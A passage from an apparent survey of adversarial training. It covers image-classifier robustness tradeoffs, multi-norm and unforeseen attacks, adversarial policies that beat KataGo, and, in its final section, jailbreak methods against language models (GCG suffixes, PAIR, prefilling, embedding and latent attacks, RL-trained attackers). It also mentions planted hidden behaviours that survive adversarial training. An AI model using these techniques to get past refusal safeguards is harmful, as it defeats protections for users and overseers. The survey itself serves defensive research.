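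Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off some units during training. On SVHN, with TRADES at β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout closed about half of the gap. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and for plain PGD training robust accuracy fell slightly. Because dropout improved both accuracies on SVHN, at least some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training there was avoidable.

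### Too little data

When data is scarce, training for robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy even if a perfect robust classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression without noise in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showing that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add an altered version of the input, (1, 1, 0), which also has the correct output 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1).

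The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now off by ½. If the inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough training examples, the learner would recover the true weights and this extra error would disappear. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already described a similar effect with a staircase-shaped function.

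Raghunathan and colleagues report the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and it reduced clean accuracy only as the dataset grew. Both trends could be true at different dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in a simplified model with a weak adversary, the gap first grows and then shrinks as data are added. With a strong adversary, whose changes can alter the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

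Raghunathan and colleagues also combined PGD training with the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had used. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The gap in clean accuracy between PGD training and ordinary training on the same images fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show that more data would close the remaining gap.

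The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When the attacker could rotate and shift the images instead of altering individual pixel values, training on the worst of ten random changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Small rotations and shifts occur naturally in photographs, which may be why learning to ignore them helps.

### An objective that demands constant predictions

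In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the training objective. The usual worst-case loss keeps the correct answer fixed while the image changes, so it trains the model to give the same prediction across the whole perturbation set.

Suppose two blurry images are within ε of each other, and their true probabilities of showing a cat are 80% and 60%. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible. But if the adversary can turn either image into the other, the model's worst-case divergences from the original images' true probabilities are about 0.09 and 0.10. A model that outputs 70% for both has divergences of about 0.03 and 0.02, so it does better on the usual objective.

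Pang and colleagues propose comparing each prediction with the true probabilities at the altered image instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in x+\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

This objective, called SCORE, gives the perfectly accurate model a loss of zero. In a one-dimensional test with known true probabilities, the usual objective produced a curve that was too flat, while SCORE followed the true curve closely.

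Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues train with a squared-error loss that limits a related version of SCORE. Trained with a million synthetic images, their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench in 2022. This result supports using squared error in practice, but not necessarily their explanation of why robustness lowers ordinary accuracy.

The explanation applies only where the true probabilities change within the perturbation set. If a photograph clearly shows a dog and no allowed change makes that less certain, the two objectives agree. Given the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured and mostly clear labels, SCORE would treat few images differently. Some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, and attacks on robust networks change what people see in some images, so the effect is probably real but too small to explain most of the lost accuracy.

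Current methods often relax the robustness requirement for selected images. Wang and colleagues gained clean accuracy by using weaker attacks near the decision boundary, which again suggests that part of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, select images by the direction of the attack. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which small changes keep an image looking natural. In each batch, they train on the half of the attacks that follow those directions most closely and replace the rest with clean images. They report better clean accuracy with no loss of robustness and about 24% more training time. Some of the gain may come simply from training on more clean images, as in the half-attacked batches of Tsipras and colleagues.

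### The gap across published models

Papers on robust models often leave out the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, which makes it hard to see how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, collects these comparisons for 186 models on RobustBench. The gaps are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points, and the numbers in brackets show how many models had an exact match.

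| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to a matching architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) | 17.9 |

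On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, the accuracy gap is 7.6 points, so a typical robust model makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary images as an ordinary model does. The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and, in some cases, far more training data.

For about half of the architectures, no ordinary result existed, so *VanillaBench* used the result of a related network, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. These substitutions make little difference to the average on CIFAR-10, and there were none on ImageNet.

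The CIFAR-100 figure seems to contain an error. *VanillaBench* lists its most robust CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies the proxy has 95.34% accuracy, which is exactly the figure *VanillaBench* gives for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Its CIFAR-100 figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%, which would make the gap 5.6 points. If the same mistake affects other proxies, the average of 17.5 is much too high. The figure of 14.0 for exact matches is safer, though it covers only ten models.

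Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many of the ordinary results come from the papers that introduced each architecture, and newer training methods might improve them and widen the gap. But about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test used extra data, which narrows the gap.

The averages also combine old and new models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year covered. Better architectures, longer training and synthetic data have all helped to narrow the gap with ordinary models, but on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, the smallest gap between a robust model and an exactly matched ordinary one is still 2.2 points.

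### Uneven losses across classes

Accuracy can fall much more in some classes than it does on average. With ten equally common classes, an average drop of 8 points could consist of drops of 4 points in eight classes and 24 in the other two. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes research that found both clean and robust accuracy to be uneven across classes after adversarial training. One remedy is to give the weaker classes more weight in the training loss, but the survey reports that adjusting these weights during training lowered overall performance.

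Yang and colleagues point out that mistakes on a rare class may hardly affect overall accuracy, and suggest trying to preserve accuracy in every class. Anyone choosing a robust model should therefore compare its accuracy with an ordinary model's in each class, especially if some mistakes are more serious than others.

### What robust models do better

Adversarial training can also have benefits beyond resistance to attack. When Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, it looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

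They also attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. Images altered to fool an ordinary network still looked like noisy originals, but images altered to fool a robust network often looked like members of another class. Blending such an image with its original gave a fairly smooth transition between the two classes, similar to those from image generators. The robust networks' gradients led to meaningful changes, which is also some evidence against gradient masking.

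A likely explanation is that a robust network can't rely on fragile features, so it more often uses features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two Gaussian classes, where robust training can bring the gradient closer to the direction between the two class averages. The evidence from photographs is mostly visual, and Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments exploratory. A gradient can look sensible to a person without correctly explaining the prediction.

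Robust networks can also be better starting points for new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones after further training on other image datasets, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

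## Attacks outside the set used in training

The min-max objective covers only changes inside the perturbation set 𝒮, so a network can be perfectly robust to those changes and still fail on one outside 𝒮. Training on one set often gives some protection against others, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 lost accuracy sharply once the attacker could go slightly beyond 0.3. PGD also made it look far more robust to ℓ2 changes than it was. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) attributes this to thresholds in the network's first layer, where a unit computes something like max(0, x − 0.3) for a pixel value x. Raising a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 leaves the output at zero. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 2 can pass the threshold by turning four blank pixels fully to ink,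 but PGD misses this change because the gradient at a blank pixel is zero.

The thresholds probably explain the sharp drop above 0.3 too. On CIFAR-10, where thresholds don't work, accuracy fell more smoothly as ε grew.

### Training on several sets

If an attacker may use any of n perturbation sets, the natural remedy is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. The "max" strategy runs one attack per set and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

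$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The "average" strategy trains on all the results:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Suppose one network has losses of 0.1 and 2.0 under two attacks, and another has a loss of 1.2 under both. The first network has the lower average loss (1.05 against 1.2), but the second has the lower maximum (1.2 against 2.0). An attacker who can choose between the attacks does more damage to the first network, so the maximum measures security better. Training on either the average or the maximum multiplies the computation needed for the attacks by n.

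### A proved conflict between norms

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one set of perturbations can rule out robustness to another. They reuse the invented problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 times the label.

As before, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with ε = 2 can flip the strong feature, but spreading that budget over the weak features would move each by only 0.0002.

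Positive examples after the ℓ∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as negative examples after the ℓ1 attack, because in both groups the strong feature is +1 in 95% of cases and the weak features average −0.03. If a classifier labels 70% of these inputs positive, it gets 30% of the first group wrong and 70% of the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error of a classifier that ignores its input.

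They prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small shifts of the image. If the strong feature is a single pixel and the attacker can shift the image by up to three pixels both horizontally and vertically, that pixel can land in any of 49 places. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all 49 places and using only the weak features, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse those features.

The conflict is much milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained separate CIFAR-10 networks that kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks (ε = 4/255) and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks (ε = 2000/255). Without any conflict, one network could keep 66.2% when the attacker picks the more effective attack for each image. On this test, the max strategy reached 61.1%, the average strategy 59.4%, and the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks 16.4%.

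### Multi-norm steepest descent

The max strategy gives the right training example only if each attack finds its own maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* replaces the separate attacks with a single search, multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current change δ, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the image gradient once.
2. For each norm p, take the step vₚ that raises the loss fastest for its length in that norm, and project the result back into that norm's set: δₚ = Πₚ(δ + vₚ).
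3. Measure the loss at each δₚ and continue from the highest.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are the same as in ordinary PGD. The pure ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is very slow, so in practice the attack changes a small fraction of the values at once.

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

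| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD loses less than three points of ℓ∞ robustness and gains 37 points against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained network fails even against ℓ1 changes because it resists PGD but not gradient-free attacks.

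On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% robust accuracy against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for average. Max did worse than average on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. The two older strategies were also hard to tune on MNIST. Only 10% of the settings tried for max gave more than 40% robust accuracy, while about 40% of those for MSD gave more than 50%. Masked gradients caused most of the failures, since nearly all the networks kept over 50% when the attacks used only gradients.

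Training against each set of changes separately still leaves out combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between two kinds of change. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms doesn't strengthen the attack, because the shift in the margin is a weighted average of the two separate shifts and can't exceed the larger. Their CIFAR-10 network behaved in nearly this way, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and translations reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

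### Rotations, weather and colour

A defender can't list every change in advance, so it matters how much protection carries over to changes not used in training. Very little carries over to rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Tramèr and Boneh's averages imply that their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 9% accuracy under these changes, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network.

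*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that look like fog, snow, JPEG compression and textured noise. The attacker adjusts the settings of the effect, such as the brightness and direction of snowflakes, instead of individual pixels. Light snow with settings chosen this way caused more mistakes than heavy snow with random settings.

Using 100 ImageNet classes, they trained networks on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes and scored each against six other attacks: these four, ℓ1 changes and elastic warping. A score of 100 means the network does as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. The table shows how the scores changed as the ε used in ℓ∞ training grew.

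| Training ε (brightness levels) | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small ℓ∞ changes helps against all kinds of attack, but training on changes larger than about 8 levels makes the network better at resisting ℓ∞ changes and worse at resisting the others. The fall in clean accuracy can't be the whole reason, because an ℓ2-trained network with 68.3% clean accuracy still scored 50.5 on the unforeseen attacks. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation and scored only 50.9, compared with 50.7 for the best ℓ2-trained network.

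In a 2023 rewrite of the paper under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the test to eight attacks on the whole of ImageNet and reported plain average accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, an ℓ∞-trained one 10.0% and an ℓ2-trained one 13.9%. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. A ConvNeXt trained on ℓ∞ changes had 58.0% accuracy against such changes, 47.9% against an overlaid wood-grain pattern and 30.2% against snow. It had 12.9% against "glitch", which shifts the colour channels in horizontal bands, and 2.5% against coloured polygons.

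Another ConvNeXt, with more modern pre-training but no adversarial training, had no ℓ∞ robustness and still averaged 19.2%. Robustness to unforeseen changes therefore comes partly from good general features, which can add to the gains from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

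Kaufmann and colleagues also report that a method for training on several norms raised the CIFAR-10 average to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. Elsewhere they list an ℓ2-trained network at 45.8%, so the real gain may be closer to five percentage points.

### Perceptual distance as a wider set

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover all these changes with one set, containing every image that looks the same to a person. No formula gives that set, so they approximate it with a neural network. Let φ(x) be the list of the network's internal activations for image x, after rescaling. The distance between two images is

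$$d(x,x')=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2$$

and training minimises the worst-case loss over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting onto this set is difficult, so the attack instead maximises the lead of the best wrong class minus a penalty, λ·max(0, d − ε), which is zero inside the set.

In a test of the distance, people looked at pairs of original and attacked images and said whether the two differed. Across seven kinds of attack, the distance computed with AlexNet had a 0.94 correlation with how often people noticed a change. Pixel norms give very different sizes to changes that people find equally noticeable, so an ℓ∞ set large enough to include warped images would also include badly degraded ones.

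The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. Neither perceptual network was trained on any of the four attacks in the middle columns. One was trained using its own activations to measure distance, and the other using AlexNet's.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
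| Max over all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training gives better results than training on the four attacks themselves and takes about a quarter of the time. But the AlexNet version has 15 points less clean accuracy and 20 points less ℓ∞ robustness than ℓ∞ training, and the full perceptual attack still succeeds on nine images in ten. The wider set describes the goal better than a norm does, but training is still far from making models robust to the whole set.

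It also leaves out changes that people can see, such as a sticker on a road sign. *Position* (2024), a paper on open problems in this area, points out that most work on unforeseen attacks has the same limit. It adds that researchers have little idea which new attacks a given defence will withstand.

### Go programs

In the board game Go, the rules define exactly what an attacker may do, so no ε is needed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary plays poorly in general, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than the 64 KataGo needs for superhuman play.

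KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions:

| KataGo version | New adversary's strategy | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
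| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a board position then blocks its reply.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation and without access to the earlier rounds, used another form of the ring attack and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

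To a person, these rings are all the same trick and equally easy to counter, but the retrained programs seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness. The training did make attacks harder, since beating the final version at higher search settings took more computation than beating the original. But Go should be an easy case, because the choice of moves is limited and the program was already far better than any human, so these results are a bad sign for messier problems.

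### Adversaries that build the scene

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, do without an original image altogether. Their adversary controls a program that draws scenes from a list of settings u, each between 0 and 1, for things like lighting, furniture and body pose. The program also produces the correct answer for every scene, so the adversary can make large changes without making the label wrong. The goal is to minimise the highest error over all scenes:

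$$\min_\theta\;\max_{u\in[0,1]^d}\;\ell(\theta,u)$$

Each training batch has 256 scenes. The program draws 32 at random, and 16 separate searches supply 14 each. Each search samples scene settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the distribution towards the scenes with the largest errors. The searches need no gradients, and the scenes they try also serve as training data, so little computation is wasted. The program restarts the weakest searches from time to time, which keeps the searches from all settling on the same hard scene.

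Nugent and Deng tested this on four tasks with 13 to 69 settings, using up to 150 million attack queries per task. It cut the worst error found by a factor of 2.1 on average compared with training on random scenes. For estimates of a person's joint positions, the worst error fell from 742 to 389 mm, but the median error rose from 16 to 27 mm.

The results vary between runs. On a task that involves judging the slope of a surface, the worst error had a median of 24.5° over 15 runs but was above 40° in two of them. Other runs had an average error of only 15.7° on the scenes where those two failed, so each run seems to miss different weak spots. There is also no guarantee that the search has found the true worst case, and proving it would require assumptions about how smoothly the error varies with the settings.

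The same kind of search found severe failures in large pre-trained models. In one scene, SAM 3D Body, which estimates body pose, placed joints on average more than a metre from their true positions. These models had not trained on such simple computer graphics, so the failures are weak evidence of how often they fail on photographs. Nugent and Deng have not tested whether their training helps with real scenes, which can differ from the generated ones in ways that none of the settings control.

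## Adversarial training of language models and agents

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as an email account or a web browser, and an attacker may try to take control of those tools. Researchers train models against both kinds of attack with versions of the same min-max objective, but the perturbation set, the search and the loss are all harder to define for text.

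### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one. Text also has no accepted equivalent of ε, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Ivgi and Berant limited their attacker to synonyms because the film reviews had to keep their meaning. Someone trying to jailbreak a chat model has no such constraint and can send any text.

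In practice, researchers train on a limited set of changes to the input and hope that the protection carries over to others. One common set is every way of adding m tokens to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and m = 20, there are about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. The usual search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tests them and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences for language models, reports that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. PGD training on images needs only about ten gradient steps per attack.

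The loss now concerns a whole answer instead of one label, and nobody can list every harmful answer. The attacker therefore aims for one harmful answer ŷ, chosen in advance, and the defender trains the model to give a safe answer y, usually a refusal. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the objective in roughly this form:

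$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S(x)}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Here x + δ is the altered request, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. The first term trains the model towards the safe answer, and the second trains it away from the harmful answer ŷ. Making ŷ unlikely doesn't rule out other harmful answers, so even an exact solution would give a weaker guarantee than it would for a classifier. For agents, success depends on actions, such as whether the agent sent an email, so the training program usually has to run the agent in a simulated environment to measure it.

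### Keeping a pool of attacks

*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which makes GCG affordable by improving old attacks instead of starting again for each batch. Free adversarial training reuses perturbations in a similar way. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights, and put it back in the pool.
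3. Compute the "towards" and "away" losses on the improved attacks, and add an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the weights.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

Training ran for 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. A separate 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 attacks would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

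*HarmBench* applied R2D2 to a version of Zephyr 7B, a small open model. GCG attacks succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The model also became more robust to every other attack tested, but it improved less against attacks that don't resemble GCG. One of these is PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. Xhonneux and colleagues later measured a 40% success rate for PAIR against the R2D2 model. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several different attacks.

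### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the weights can change these numbers by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move an ℓ2 distance of up to ε and search for the worst change with ten gradient steps. The altered embeddings generally match no real token, so nobody could type the attack. A model that resists it may still be vulnerable to attacks made of real text.

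Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, CAT, trains on these attacks with nearly the same losses as R2D2, including the one on harmless conversations. The difference is in the "away" loss. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer, and this loss approaches zero as that answer becomes unlikely. CAT uses log p, which falls without limit, so it needs a cutoff. The researchers could not get a model that was both robust and useful with R2D2's "away" loss.

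Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations because it compares the model with the original one, p₀:

$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

This loss is zero when the model's preference for the safe answer under attack is a fixed amount stronger than the original model's preference without an attack. A larger gap raises the loss, which makes the model less likely to end up refusing everything.

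Both methods made models more robust to real text attacks. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr trained with CAT, a quarter of the rate for R2D2, but remained effective against two of the other models. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO in the main tests, but these used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Training with CAPO's loss but without attacks brought no improvement, so the attacks were necessary. Across several models, robustness to embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with robustness to GCG, though the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that only four models were compared.

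The methods of Xhonneux and colleagues need much less computation than R2D2, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The researchers estimate that it is at least 299, based on 2,000 updates for R2D2. *HarmBench* reports 500 updates, which would reduce the ratio to about 75.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack the model's hidden activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to one another. If f is the part of the model before the attack and g is the part after it, the attacker solves

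$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

with PGD, where L is the loss for producing the harmful answer ŷ. They perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Later layers represent more abstract features than individual words, so they hoped that one such attack would stand in for many different texts.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. Refusal training uses harmful requests without attacks, and the training in the last column adds attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

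| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The continuous attacks helped in every row of the table but took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, R2D2 used about 36 times as many processor-hours as the continuous method. Processor-hours may be a fairer measure than the number of passes through the model.

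Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary adversarial training can strengthen a behaviour planted in a model and leave it hidden until its trigger appears. This finding was one reason researchers attacked hidden layers.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some text attacks to training on continuous attacks and takes about as long as CAT or CAPO. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on added text of one length can protect against much longer additions, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

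### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also be a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. Training stores the results of the search in the attacker's weights, so the trained attacker can write a new attack in one attempt. Its attacks are ordinary text, and it can learn from the target model's replies without access to that model's gradients.

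Keeping the attacks varied is difficult because an attacker that finds one successful trick can collect a high reward by repeating it. *Active Attacks* (2025) addresses this by periodically training the target model on the attacks found so far, so that old tricks stop being rewarded and the attacker has to find new ones. In a comparison between attackers, this method had a success rate of 31.28%, versus 0.07% for the previous best method, and used 6% more computation.

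Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train the attacker and defender continuously. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the same model plays both roles:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones look suspicious.
2. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
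3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a reward for keeping the original intent.
5. The program updates the model on both roles.

Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score must be at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the scoring model, and a defender that refuses everything also meets the condition. Training also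 includes extra rewards and isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the trained defender is safe.

On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play training reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5%. Self-play also reduced PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%, but an attack spread over several turns of conversation still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%. The self-play attacks were single messages, so protection may again have carried over poorly to a different kind of attack.

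Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

Other researchers use separate models for the attacker and the defender. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training the defender, with the attacker frozen, and updating the attacker. The attacker first needs ordinary training on examples, because an off-the-shelf chat model often refuses to write attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker writes a whole task for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which covers both safety and usefulness.

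### Refusing harmless requests

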